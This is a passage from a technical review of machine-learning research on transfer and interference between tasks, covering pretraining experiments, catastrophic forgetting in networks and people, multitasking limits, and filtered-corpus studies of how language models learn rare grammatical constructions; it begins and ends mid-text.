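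*Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) studied transfer from ImageNet to retinal photographs and chest X-rays, with over 200,000 training images of each kind. Pretraining hardly affected the final scores but made learning faster. The team then replaced the pretrained weights with random ones that had the same mean and variance in each layer. This destroyed every learned feature, but the new weights still sped up training considerably.

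They also found signs of genuine reuse. Keeping only the first layer's pretrained weights gave the largest single gain in speed, and the researchers concluded that meaningful reuse was limited to the lowest two layers or blocks of layers. But the first layer's contribution was very generic, since edge detectors that the researchers generated from a formula worked just as well there.

Raghu and colleagues found that pretraining helped a large network more when data was scarce, but they attributed most of the benefit to the network being too big for so little data. Reused features would be expected to matter most in this setting, because a network has too few examples to learn good ones itself. The team scored networks by the probability of ranking a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. Pretraining raised the large network's score from 96.4% to 96.7% with the full retina dataset,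 and from 92.2% to 94.6% with only 5,000 images. The team based its explanation on two smaller networks, which scored 93.6% from scratch on the 5,000 images and gained at most 0.3 points from pretraining.

With 10,000 images, the large network scored 93.3% from scratch, 94.8% with pretrained weights, and 94.4% with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the pretrained ones. By the formula above, the matched random weights retained 73% of the benefit of pretraining. That leaves about a quarter of the benefit that learned features could explain, though these scores have no error bars.

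Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang made a stronger case for reuse in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020). They cut the second task's images into blocks, in the extreme case single pixels, and shuffled them. This destroys shapes but keeps the pixel values. On photographs and clip art, the accuracy advantage of pretraining shrank as the blocks got smaller, as one would expect if the network had been reusing features of shape. On rough sketches, which look little like photographs, the advantage didn't shrink this way.

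Pretrained networks learned at a fairly stable speed whatever the block size, while networks trained from scratch became much slower as the blocks shrank. Neyshabur and colleagues attributed this to low-level statistics of the pixels, which shuffling preserves. But Yu and Guth later got a speed-up from random pixels, whose statistics differ from those of photographs, so the scale and covariance of the weights are plausible alternative explanations. These experiments suggest that a gain in accuracy on new examples is better evidence of reused features than a gain in speed.

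Networks with the same pretraining end up with similar features, which is a further argument for reuse, though a weaker one than it seems. On a scale from 0 to 1, Neyshabur and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.82 in the first block of layers between two pretrained networks after training on X-rays, and 0.009 between two networks trained from random weights. But two networks that start with the same weights and barely change will be similar whether or not their features are useful, and Raghu and colleagues found that the lower layers of large networks change little during training even when they start from random weights.

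### Attention or feed-forward layers?

Two studies from 2026 selectively reset weights in transformers trained on artificial data before text. Both compared attention with the feed-forward layers (the transformer's ordinary layers of neurons), but they reached opposite conclusions about natural language.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) generated its data with a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. At every step, a small network with random weights determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Each sequence uses a new random network, so a transformer has to infer the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained first on 164 million tokens of this data and then on web text reached a perplexity of 13.82, compared with 14.66 without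 the first stage and 14.36 when the first stage used nested brackets.

The team then reset one component at a time between the two stages. Resetting attention did the most damage on both web text and code. On web text, resetting the feed-forward and normalisation weights worked better than keeping them, while on code it made almost no difference.

Lee and colleagues also looked for "prefix-matching" heads, which carry out part of the mechanism of an induction head. They fed the model a random sequence twice in a row and measured how strongly each head, at a token in the second copy, attended to the token that had followed the same token in the first copy. They then subtracted the head's score on a sequence without repetition. A head counted as prefix-matching if its result exceeded the 99th percentile for heads with random weights, so about 1% of random heads pass by definition. Models trained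 on the automata had 22 times as many prefix-matching heads as models with random weights, which is roughly a fifth of all their heads.

This shows that training on automata produces heads that can look up earlier occurrences, but not that these heads account for the improvement on text, since the team did not disable them and used untrained models for comparison. Ordinary training on text also produces induction heads.

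The same study included a control for weight statistics. A 400-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 17.83 when trained from scratch and 16.32 when trained on the automata first. Starting it from random weights that matched the "first-order statistics" of the automata-trained weights gave 17.77, only 4% of the benefit. But if "first-order" refers to means alone, the control did not match the size of the weights.

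In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used simpler data, such as lists to sort, merge or deduplicate. After training on 2.1 million tokens of this data, a small language model needed 55% as much web text to match the ordinary model's loss. The team then kept either the attention or the feed-forward layers and reset everything else. For natural language, keeping only the feed-forward layers worked best and reduced the text needed to 42%. Keeping only attention worked best for pure Java code, while keeping all the weights worked best for documented code and for mathematics problems written in words.

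They also ran tests on very small transformers, which show how much a reset can change the result. In one task, the network reads 30 pairs of symbols and must recall the partner of one symbol. The table gives its accuracy after different first stages. Networks trained from scratch averaged 11.3%.

| First stage | All weights kept | Only attention kept | Only feed-forward layers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
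| Copying a sequence | 18.8% | 99.0% | 7.0% |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| Nested brackets, four kinds | 98.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |
| Cellular automaton with one fixed rule | 10.5% | 11.6% | 8.7% |

The attention weights learned on the copying task gave a very large benefit on recall, but the other weights masked it, so keeping all the weights made the copying task seem barely helpful. For the bracket task, neither component was enough alone, so testing only single components would have missed the transfer completely.

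Jiang and colleagues used these small tasks to test several explanations of the benefit that do not depend on what the model had learned. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes exactly, removed nearly all of the benefit except in a sorting task. Useful attention heads tended to focus on a few tokens, but forcing heads in an untrained model to do the same did not reproduce the benefit.

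### Why the two studies disagree

Lee and colleagues reset one component and kept the rest, while Jiang and colleagues kept one and reset the rest. This difference explains little, because attention and feed-forward layers make up nearly all the weights that pass from one stage to the next. Resetting attention is therefore almost the same as keeping only the feed-forward layers. The main exception is the normalisation weights, which Lee and colleagues left in place when they reset attention.

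The artificial data are a more likely reason. Each automaton sequence has its own rule, which the model must work out from context, and attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Sorting follows the same rule in every sequence, so a network can store more of it in the feed-forward layers. The small recall experiments partly support this. Attention trained on an automaton with one fixed rule did not help, as this explanation predicts, but attention trained on copying did, even though copying also has a fixed rule. The benefit may depend on how much the first task requires the network to look things up in earlier text.

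The amount of training also differed greatly. Lee and colleagues used 164 million tokens with a vocabulary of 10,000 grid patches, which gives the feed-forward layers much more opportunity to specialise in patterns that are useless for text. Jiang and colleagues used a few million tokens with about 100 symbols, and most of their language models were less than a tenth of the size. Neither team trained the same model on both kinds of data with the same resets, the obvious way to separate these explanations.

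The two studies roughly agree that attention matters for code. But training the small networks to remove duplicates gave them attention weights that were useful for recall, while for natural language Jiang and colleagues got more from the feed-forward layers. The location of the transfer therefore seems to depend on both tasks, and probably on the model too.

### The controls a transfer claim needs

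These results suggest four controls for anyone who wants to argue that two tasks share a representation because one speeds up the other.

| Control | Procedure | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled weights | Multiply each trained layer by one number that restores its original size, then train on B | Larger weights speed up learning |
| Matched statistics | Draw random weights with each trained layer's mean and variance, or shuffle the trained weights within each layer | Any weights with the same distribution would help |
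| Unrelated source task | Spend the same number of steps on a task without the supposed shared variable | Any consistent training would help |
| Selective resets | Reset each component in turn, and also keep each one alone | The benefit comes from a different component, or one component conceals it |

The unrelated task needs the most care. If it makes B harder to learn, as training on random strings did before English, it can make a weak result look strong. A better choice is data that resembles task A in everything but the structure of interest. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the tokens within their training sequences, which kept the symbols but destroyed their order. Accuracy on the small tasks fell to about the level of training from scratch or below. Hu and colleagues' imitations of the bracket language are stricter still, because they kept its local frequencies but not its matching rule.

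Rescaling and matched statistics take little extra compute because they reuse a network already trained on A, but Jiang and colleagues reported their weight-shuffling test only for the small tasks, so it is unclear how much of their gain on natural language would remain after shuffling. Selective resets take more compute because every combination of components requires another full run on B, and a researcher who resets only one component at a time can miss benefits that depend on several together.

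## Interference between tasks as a sign of shared resources

Interference tests measure how much task B harms performance on task A, whereas transfer tests measure how much training on A helps with B. If both abilities depend on the same weights or activity, changing these for one task should disturb the other, and using them for both at once should disturb at least one.

The test has two versions. In the sequential version, a researcher trains a network on task A, then on task B, and then retests it on A. In the simultaneous version, the network has already learned both tasks, and the researcher makes it do both in a single pass from input to output.

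Sequential interference = score on A before training on B − score on A after training on B

Simultaneous cost = mean score with A and B done separately − mean score with both done at once

A network trained on task A and then on task B tends to lose its ability to do A, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Ordinary training on B adjusts the weights only to reduce errors on B, regardless of the effect on A.

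### An A–B–A experiment on people and networks

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, gave the same sequential test to 305 people and 305 small networks. People saw a fictional plant and turned a dial to show where on a circular planet it grew in summer, and then where in winter. After each answer, they saw the correct position. They had to memorise each plant's summer position, but the winter positions followed a rule. In task A, every plant's winter position was the same angle from its summer position, for example 120 degrees clockwise.

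After 120 trials with six plants, task B began without warning and used six new plants. The rule stayed the same for the Same group (103 people), shifted by 30 degrees for the Near group (101) and by 180 degrees for the Far group (101). After 120 trials of task B, everyone went back to the first six plants. They got feedback only on summer positions, so they could not relearn the winter rule.

The team scored each answer as 1 minus the error divided by 180 degrees, so random guessing averages 0.5. Transfer was the change in winter accuracy between the last round of task A and the first round of task B. Interference was the probability of using rule B in the retest. To estimate it, the team measured the angle between each winter answer and the plant's correct summer position, then fitted two bell-shaped distributions to these angles, one centred on each rule.

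Each person had a matching network, which received the same trials in the same order, repeated 100 times. The networks had one input unit per plant, 50 linear hidden units and four outputs that gave the summer and winter positions as coordinates. The table shows their results.

| | Same | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter accuracy lost at the switch to B, relative to Same | 0 | 0.13–0.14 | 0.94 |
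| Rule used when retested on A | A (identical to B) | B | A |
| Principal angle between the two tasks' hidden activity | 0° | 0° | 90° |
| Dimensions of hidden activity after learning B | unchanged | unchanged | doubled |
| Loss at the start of task B | falls at once | falls at once | plateau, then falls |

Near rules therefore gave good transfer and complete forgetting of rule A, while Far rules gave poor transfer and no forgetting. A principal angle of 0 degrees guarantees only that the tasks share one direction, but the number of dimensions did not change, so the tasks used the same plane.

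### Why the networks behaved this way

The networks had never seen task B's plants, so whatever transferred must have been in the weights from the hidden units to the outputs. After task A, any hidden activity that produces a summer position also produces the winter position 120 degrees further round. When the network learns where a new plant grows in summer, its winter answer also moves to the position given by rule A.

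If the new rule is 30 degrees off, the network can correct its winter answers by adjusting these output weights. The old plants depend on the same weights, so their winter answers shift too. Each plant has its own input unit, so training on task B cannot change the hidden activity that task A's plants produce. At the start of the retest, only the readout of that activity had changed. Holton and colleagues describe the shift as the corruption of existing representations, which overstates the damage.

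With a shift of 180 degrees, the network cannot use the old plane for the new plants. The correction after a summer trial pushes a plant's hidden activity in one direction, and the correction after the winter trial pushes it back. Learning therefore stalls until the network has built new directions from very small initial weights, which explains the plateau in the loss. The network then represents the new rule in a separate plane, without changing the old one.

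Opposite rules lead to unrelated representations because the network outputs the summer and winter positions together, as four numbers, and the correct answers under each rule form a plane in that four-dimensional space. The angle between two such planes is half the difference between the rules. It is 15 degrees for the Near tasks and 90 degrees for the Far tasks, which makes the Far tasks as different as they can be for a linear network.

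In the Far condition, the transfer score dropped by 0.94, much more than the drop of about 0.5 expected from random guessing. The networks must have applied rule A to the new plants, which put their answers almost opposite the correct positions for task B. A transfer score can therefore be very bad because a network reuses what it learned.

People showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Their winter accuracy at the switch fell by about 0.18 more in the Far group than in the Near group, and errors in the Far group were widely scattered, as if people had started afresh. In the retest, the probability of using rule B was about 0.2 higher in the Near group than in the Far group, excluding the 14% of people in those groups who never learned rule B. Both differences appeared in an initial sample and a replication, and the team preregistered its hypotheses.

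### Lumpers and splitters, rich and lazy learning

The average for the Near group combines two patterns of behavior. In the retest, 38 of the 80 people who had learned rule B mostly used it on the old plants, and the other 42 mostly went back to rule A. Holton and colleagues call the first group lumpers and the second splitters, terms that Charles Darwin used for naturalists who merged species or divided them.

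Lumpers lost 0.06 in accuracy when task B began, while splitters lost 0.21. Lumpers were also better at predicting the winter position of one plant without having received any winter feedback on it (0.81 against 0.69). Splitters remembered the summer positions better (0.67 against 0.60), so lumpers were not simply paying more attention. Splitters were also better at recalling whether a plant had first appeared in the first or second half of the study (90% correct against 76%).

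The team reproduced most of these differences by changing only the size of the networks' initial input weights. With very small weights, a network starts with almost no hidden activity. The activity that develops during training reflects the structure of the task, in this case a plane in which all the plants follow one rule. This is called rich learning. With large random weights, each plant starts with its own strong pattern across the hidden units. Training changes these patterns little and mostly adjusts the weights from the hidden units to the outputs, which is called lazy learning. A lazy network can memorise each plant's positions, but little in its training pushes it to find the rule.

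| Near condition | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of using rule B in the retest | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Winter accuracy lost at the switch to B | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy on the plant without winter feedback | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Principal angle between the tasks | 0.49° | 75.10° |

The rich networks' loss of 0.17 matches the loss from applying the old rule exactly, which is 30/180. The lazy networks' loss is close to the loss from guessing. The 75-degree angle between their planes is about the average smallest angle between two random planes in a 50-dimensional space, so it is not evidence of even slight sharing.

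This is the best evidence in the study that shared representations cause interference. The tasks, the trials and the number of units were the same, and both kinds of network learned both tasks, so their final training scores would not have revealed the difference. The study does not show that splitters' brains work like lazy networks, because the team recorded no brain activity and the size of a network's initial weights has no direct biological counterpart. However, the team tried three other methods of reducing interference, including replaying old examples and giving the network separate modules, and none matched the splitters as well.

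The rich networks also show a limit of the sequential test. They had lost rule A by the time they had learned rule B, so the two abilities never existed together. The result shows that B developed through the representation built for A, but a network that had to keep both rules would need a different arrangement.

### Why more sharing does not mean more interference

Two tasks can avoid interference whether they share all their resources or none. In the Same condition, the tasks shared everything, but the networks forgot nothing because task B required the same outputs from the same hidden activity. The Far networks also forgot nothing, because their tasks had no resources in common. Interference appears when two tasks share resources but need to use them in conflicting ways.

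Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, worked this out exactly for a network with a single layer of linear weights. In his model, a few underlying variables determine both the input and the correct output. Two tasks can be similar in how the variables appear in the input (feature similarity, f) or in how the correct output depends on them (readout similarity, r). Both are correlations, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. When there are many more inputs than underlying variables, the results are:

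Transfer = f(2r − f)

Retention = 1 − f²(f² − 2fr + 1)

Transfer is the score on B after training only on A, and retention is the score on A after training on B. On both scales, 1 is perfect, 0 is the score of an untrained network, and a negative score is worse than an untrained network's.

A network trained on task A responds to an input from task B with f times the output that A would require. Its mean squared error on B is 1 − 2fr + f², while an untrained network that outputs zero has an error of 1. Transfer is the reduction in error, f(2r − f).

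| Feature similarity f | Readout similarity r | Transfer to B | Retention of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Familiar inputs that need new outputs are the harmful combination, because the network responds strongly to these inputs and its responses are wrong. New inputs that need familiar outputs are less harmful because they cause no forgetting, but they also bring no transfer when f is 0.

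The effect of similarity is also non-monotonic. If the readouts are identical, forgetting is f²(1 − f)², which is zero when f is 0 or 1 and peaks at about 6% when f is 0.5. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, likewise found that forgetting was greatest at intermediate similarity when tasks depended on similar features. For a fixed readout similarity r, transfer is highest when f equals r and declines as f rises further, so making the inputs more alike can make transfer worse.

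Hiratani checked the main predictions on images of handwritten digits, using a network with a nonlinear hidden layer. Scrambling the pixels between tasks left performance on the first task largely intact. Keeping the images but changing the required outputs pushed both transfer and retention below the untrained level. When readouts were nearly identical, retention at first dipped at intermediate feature similarity, as predicted, but the dip disappeared after long training.

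The single-layer model cannot explain the plant experiment. Each plant had its own input unit, so the two tasks shared no inputs, and the model's formulas predict neither transfer nor forgetting. The Near networks showed both because their hidden layer represented the two sets of plants in the same plane. An experimenter's description of how similar two tasks are is therefore a poor substitute for measuring overlap inside the network.

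The model also uses one set of output weights for both tasks. If it forgets A after learning B, training on B may have changed the hidden representation, or it may have changed only the output weights, as happened with the plants. To tell these apart, a researcher can fit a new readout for A, as after a failed transfer. If performance on A recovers fully, the hidden representation still contained the information A needs.

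### Similar tasks learned side by side

Similar tasks can also slow each other down when people learn them together. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, Menghi, Johnston and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to predict whether a seed would grow. For one kind of seed, the answer depended on the amounts of water and sunlight, and for another, on its horizontal and vertical position on a map. Trials of the two tasks alternated irregularly, and both sets of features were always on the screen, so people had to ignore one set. The two tasks had the same structure for half of the participants, and structures at right angles to each other for the other half.

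Accuracy during training was lower when the two tasks had the same structure (60%) than when they had different ones (67%), the opposite of what the researchers expected. In a later test without feedback, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Magnetic recordings of brain activity suggest a reason. In the same-structure group, corresponding stimuli from the two tasks evoked similar activity at first but dissimilar activity by the later test.

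Neural networks trained on simplified versions of the tasks behaved in three different ways, depending on how the inputs encoded the features:

- When the features of the two tasks were at right angles, it made no difference whether the structures matched.
- When the two tasks used identical features, matching structures made learning much faster, because the network could treat both tasks as one.
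- When the features were partly aligned, matching structures made learning slower, as in people.

Interference appeared only for partly similar features. Menghi and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Holton and colleagues because their participants learned the tasks side by side rather than one after the other. This is plausible, but the experiments differ in many other ways, such as whether participants had to ignore half of the display, and neither team compared the two schedules on the same tasks.

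### Doing two tasks at once

The simultaneous test avoids the problem that learning B can destroy A, but it needs a network that can receive two instructions at once. In *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures*, Musslick, Saxe and colleagues (2017) used a network with a separate input unit for each of nine tasks. Each task linked a group of five stimulus features to a group of five output units, only one of which was correct. To test two tasks together, they switched on both task units and measured how much of the activity in each group of outputs was on the correct unit.

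The experiment used six training environments, with 100 networks trained in each. Depending on the environment, tasks with different outputs shared from none to all five of their stimulus features. When tasks shared more features, the networks learned more similar weights from the task units to the hidden layer and did worse at performing two tasks at once. The unfamiliarity of having two task units active at once cannot explain this difference, because it was the same in every environment.

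In a second experiment, the team kept the tasks fixed and varied how similar these task weights were before training. When the tasks used the same stimulus features, networks that started with more similar weights learned faster but were worse at multitasking. When the tasks had few features in common, sharing through similar weights sped up learning less but still made multitasking worse.

For a simplified linear version of the network, Musslick and colleagues derived a formula for this trade-off:

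t² ∝ Q / M

Here t is the time needed to learn all the tasks, M is the number of groups of inputs (and of outputs), and Q is the largest number of tasks the network can do at once. If M is 4, a network that can do only one task at a time learns twice as fast as one that can do four. It learns faster because every task that uses a given group of inputs trains the same weights.

Practice at doing two tasks together can remove the interference between them. Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, report the same trade-off in deep networks that process images and location data from a simulated drone. Training on one task at a time generally led to shared representations, while training on several tasks at once led to separate ones, because sharing then caused errors. Training a network to do A and B together before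 testing it for interference may therefore create the separation that the test finds.

### Interference through a third task

Two tasks can interfere even if they share no inputs or outputs. In the extended Stroop test, for example, a person could say the ink colour aloud while pressing a button for the word's meaning. If the person has also learned to press a button for the ink colour, the ink activates that response too, and it competes with the correct button press.

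Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2021) turned this into a general method in *Topological limits to the parallel processing capability of network architectures*. They draw each task as a point and join two points if the tasks share an input or an output, or if a third task links the input of one to the output of the other. The maximum number of tasks the network should be able to do at once is the size of the largest set of points with no joins between them. This number is two if the network has learned only ink-to-speech and word-to-button, and it falls to one once the network also learns ink-to-button.

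Researchers trained 400 networks on 4 to 30 tasks each, with weights fixed so that tasks with the same input had to share a hidden representation. The best multitasking accuracy dropped once the number of simultaneous tasks exceeded the predicted limit.

Tasks picked at random are much less likely to be compatible than the limit suggests. If conflicts are spread fairly evenly among the tasks and any two tasks conflict with probability p, the chance that n tasks are all compatible is roughly (1 − p) raised to the power n(n − 1)/2, the number of pairs. With p at 0.2, this chance is 80% for two tasks, 11% for five and about 1 in 23,000 for ten. The formula does not depend on the size of the network, so a larger network improves these odds very little if the proportion of conflicting pairs stays the same.

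This result makes the simultaneous test harder to interpret. If performance drops when a network runs two tasks together, the drop may come from a third task, and the two may share no representation. To find out, a researcher would have to train a second network without the third task and see whether the drop disappears.

Petri and colleagues also propose a way to infer which tasks share representations when the relationships between tasks are unknown. They average a network's activity over all the stimuli for each task, correlate these averages between tasks, and treat a correlation above 0.5 as a sign of sharing. This needs only one set of measurements per task, whereas testing every combination of tasks quickly becomes impossible as their number grows. However, they acknowledge that sharing happens at the level of individual stimulus features, which the averages may not reflect. A high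 correlation may therefore mean only that the tasks use the same units.

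## Removing or adding experience in the training data

Transfer and interference experiments teach tasks in an order or mixture that the researcher chooses, but a language model normally learns all its abilities together from one large corpus of text. To study that ordinary case, researchers train matched networks from scratch on corpora that differ only in whether they contain examples relevant to ability A, and then test ability B. Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, call this method controlled rearing or filtered-corpus training. Nobody could run such an experiment on children, because it would mean controlling everything they hear.

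### The procedure

A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Find the examples relevant to A with a search pattern or a grammatical analysis of each sentence, and check by hand how many the search misses.
2. Remove them and fill the space with other text from the corpus, so that the number of tokens stays the same.
3. Make a control corpus by removing an equal amount of unrelated text and filling the space in the same way.
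4. Train several networks on each corpus with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and the order of the text.
5. Test every network on B with the same items, none of which appear in the training text.

Contribution of A's examples to B = mean score on B after removing unrelated text − mean score on B after removing A's examples

The experiment needs the control corpus to check whether losing text of any kind would lower the score, and several seeds to check whether the drop comes from chance variation in a single training run.

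The networks' losses on their own corpora can't be compared, because removing or altering text changes how predictable the rest is. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) therefore tests its networks on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and keeps only the pairs that work for every version of the corpus. To see how far short word sequences alone could explain a result, the researchers also train a 5-gram model on each corpus, which predicts each word from the four before it.

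Misra and Kim recommend checking first that networks trained on the full corpus have the ability in question. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) shows why. For each of ten children, it compares networks trained without the child's own speech with networks trained without an equal amount of random speech. Removing the child's speech made new text harder to predict, by 0.257 bits per word, but changed accuracy on two grammar tests by less than a quarter of a percentage point. All the networks scored about 58% on one test and 52% on the other, where guessing gives 50%, so they had little grammatical ability to lose. The small change in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the child's speech teaches the networks no grammar.

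### "A beautiful five days"

Misra and Mahowald (2024) applied the method to phrases such as "a beautiful five days" in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*. These phrases are unusual in English because "a" normally goes with a singular noun, and a number normally comes before an adjective. Their corpus had about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 12. They found 2,448 examples, in about 0.02% of the utterances.

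They trained three transformers on each version of the corpus and tested them on 2,027 new phrases. Each phrase had four corrupted versions, which swapped the adjective and the number or left out the article, the adjective or the number. A network passed an item only if it gave the correct phrase a higher score than all four. The score was

[log p(phrase | preceding words) − log u(phrase)] / number of tokens in the phrase

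where p is the network's probability and u is the probability from the frequencies of single tokens. Subtracting log u prevents a network from preferring a phrase merely because its words are common.

Networks trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the items, and those trained with every detected example removed passed 47%. The 47% is well above the 20% that a network would pass by ranking the five versions at random. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent even though all four involve the same correct phrase. Models that only count sequences of two or four words passed none.

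In another version of the corpus, the researchers rewrote every example of the construction in a word order that English does not allow, as in "five beautiful a days". Networks trained on this corpus passed 37% of the items for the impossible order and about 43% for the real construction, even though they had seen only the impossible one. Something else in the corpus must therefore have supported the real construction.

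### Which related phrases mattered

To find that support, Misra and Mahowald also removed related phrases. The table shows how this affected the scores of correct phrases, compared with removing only the construction.

| Also removed | Example | Number in corpus | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pattern after "the" and similar words | the usual forty dollars fine | 15,781 | almost none |
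| "A few", "a couple" and similar phrases | a few plums | 55,373 | large drop |
| All plural measures treated as singular, including "a few" | 6 months is a long time | 62,744 | large drop |
| Enough text to make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" | | 571,874 | large drop |
| Unrelated text (control) | | 571,874 | smaller than any of the large drops |

Removing all the plural measures treated as singular from the training data made unseen examples of the "a beautiful five days" construction 36.5% less likely on average. Removing the phrases with "the" made almost no difference, even though they look the most similar to that construction. How similar two constructions look to a linguist is therefore a poor guide to which examples help.

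The large drops may not all have the same explanation. In the original corpus, adjectives are about 14.6 times as likely as numbers to follow "a" or "an". A network could use this imbalance to prefer "a beautiful five days" to "a five beautiful days" without learning anything about measures. The four-word counting model also got worse when the researchers removed the imbalance, so word statistics may fully explain that drop. The counting model did not get worse when they removed phrases such as "6 months is a long time", so a shared representation of amounts as single things is a more plausible explanation for that drop. But a transformer can also use statistics over longer distances and over categories of words, which the counting model does not capture.

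Removing the related phrases had much less effect when the construction itself stayed in the corpus. The team also split the direct examples of the construction into two halves of 1,224, and networks trained on the half with more varied words usually gave new phrases higher scores. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) also used filtered corpora and concluded that language models can generalise from indirect evidence.

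### Two kinds of evidence against a usage

Experience can also discourage a usage. Young children sometimes say things like "Mom laughed the baby", and they later stop even though adults rarely correct them. One explanation, which linguists call preemption, is that they notice people say "Mom made the baby laugh" where "Mom laughed the baby" would have meant the same thing. A rival explanation, entrenchment, is that every ordinary use of "laugh", including "the baby laughed", counts against the unusual one. The two are hard to separate in people because sentences that count for preemption also count for entrenchment.

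In *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) separated preemption from entrenchment by making two corpora for each of six verbs. They removed every sentence like "made the baby laugh" from one corpus, and the same number of other uses of the verb from the other. They trained 115-million-parameter transformers on 26 million words of conversation between children and carers, with five seeds per corpus. Then they measured the probability each network assigned to sentences such as "Tommy laughed Mary".

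Preemption predicts that these sentences become more likely when "made the baby laugh" is removed from the corpus, but for most of the verbs they became less likely. Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks learned that the two constructions are similar, because verbs such as "boil" allow both ("Dad boiled the water" and "Dad made the water boil"). Training on one construction with "laugh" would then make the other more likely too. When the researchers removed all 7,452 sentences like "made the baby laugh", across all verbs, the result went weakly in the direction that preemption predicts. This fits their explanation, since it also removed much of the evidence that the constructions are related.

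The results for single verbs are fragile because the changes to the training data were tiny. The corpus contains only 99 sentences like "made the baby laugh" with the verb "laugh", and 15 with "smile". The team also found that, during training, the losses on the two constructions usually rose or fell together after a batch containing such a sentence. But the test sentences for the two constructions share most of their words, so anything a network learns about those words tends to change both losses.

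The choice of score can also affect the conclusion. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, reported causal evidence for preemption from a 124-million-parameter model and 20 verbs. Wang and colleagues object to their measure, the difference in probability between the accepted construction and the unusual one. Removing examples of "made the baby laugh" makes a network worse at predicting that construction, so the difference shrinks even if "laughed the baby" is as unlikely as before.

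### Fillers and gaps

Researchers can also add examples of one construction and see whether the network improves on others. They have often done this with filler-gap dependencies, in which a phrase (the filler) is displaced from its usual position, leaving that position empty (the gap). In the question "What did the student make?", the filler "what" is the object of "make" but stands at the front, leaving a gap after the verb. Topicalised sentences, which move a phrase to the front for emphasis ("This robot, the student made"), and clefts ("It is these snacks that Mary bought") also contain a filler and a gap.

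These constructions look different but obey the same restrictions. For example, the gap cannot be inside a relative clause, so both "I know what Mary bought the bag that carried" and "These snacks, Mary bought the bag that carried" are ungrammatical. Linguists call a structure that blocks the link between filler and gap an island. Many have proposed that people use one shared representation for all filler-gap dependencies. If a network does the same, training it on examples of one construction should help it with the others.

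Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, tested this with sets of four sentences:

| | With a filler | Without a filler |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | It is these snacks that Mary bought today. | *It is apparent that Mary bought today. |
| No gap | *It is these snacks that Mary bought cheese today. | It is apparent that Mary bought cheese today. |

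An asterisk marks an ungrammatical sentence. The team measured surprisal just after the verb, at "today" or "cheese", and calculated

Filler effect = surprisal with a filler − surprisal without a filler

A network that has learned the dependency should have a negative filler effect when there is a gap and a positive one when there is none. Inside an island, both effects should be close to zero.

The researchers started with an LSTM trained on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. They retrained it from scratch with 864 extra sentences, which were either clefts or topicalised sentences. Half of these had a gap, and half had neither a filler nor a gap. The table shows a statistical measure of how strongly the filler effect depends on the gap. More negative values mean better learning.

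| Construction tested | Original corpus | Clefts added | Topicalised sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions inside a sentence ("I know what Mary bought") | −0.905 | −0.954 | −1.128 |
| Clefts | −0.947 | −1.024 | −0.610 |
| Topicalised sentences with an introductory phrase | 0.200 | 0.800 | −0.115 |
| "These snacks are tough to buy" | −1.887 | −1.878 | −1.871 |

Adding clefts did not teach the network topicalisation, and Howitt and colleagues conclude that it learned each construction separately, from superficial patterns. But the original network already handled simple clefts, and the extra examples barely changed its result on them, so there was little improvement that could have spread to topicalisation. Adding topicalised sentences did not reliably teach even topicalisation itself (−0.115, not statistically significant). When extra examples hardly improve the network's handling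 of one construction, their failure to improve another is weak evidence against shared representations.

The results on islands are better evidence for the team's conclusion. After training with extra clefts, the network respected islands somewhat better in clefts and questions, but it stopped respecting them at gaps in sentences like "These snacks are tough to buy". If the network had a single representation of islands, all three should have improved. But the team retrained only one network for each set of extra sentences, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

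### When extra examples did help

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) got larger improvements on harder sentences with two gaps in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*. A parasitic gap is one that would normally be ungrammatical but becomes acceptable because of another gap, as in "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", where John's talking to someone will annoy that same person. In across-the-board movement, both phrases joined by "and" have a gap, as in "I know who John met recently and is going to hug soon".

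The researchers added 200 sentences to a Wikipedia corpus and retrained a transformer on it. Their strict score is how often the network gives "soon" a higher probability than an object such as "you" after "is going to annoy". Their lenient score is how often the filler "who" raises the probability of "soon" relative to "you", even if "you" remains more likely. Guessing would give 50% on both.

| | Original corpus | With extra sentences |
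|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps, strict score | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gaps, lenient score | 14.4% | 65.5% |
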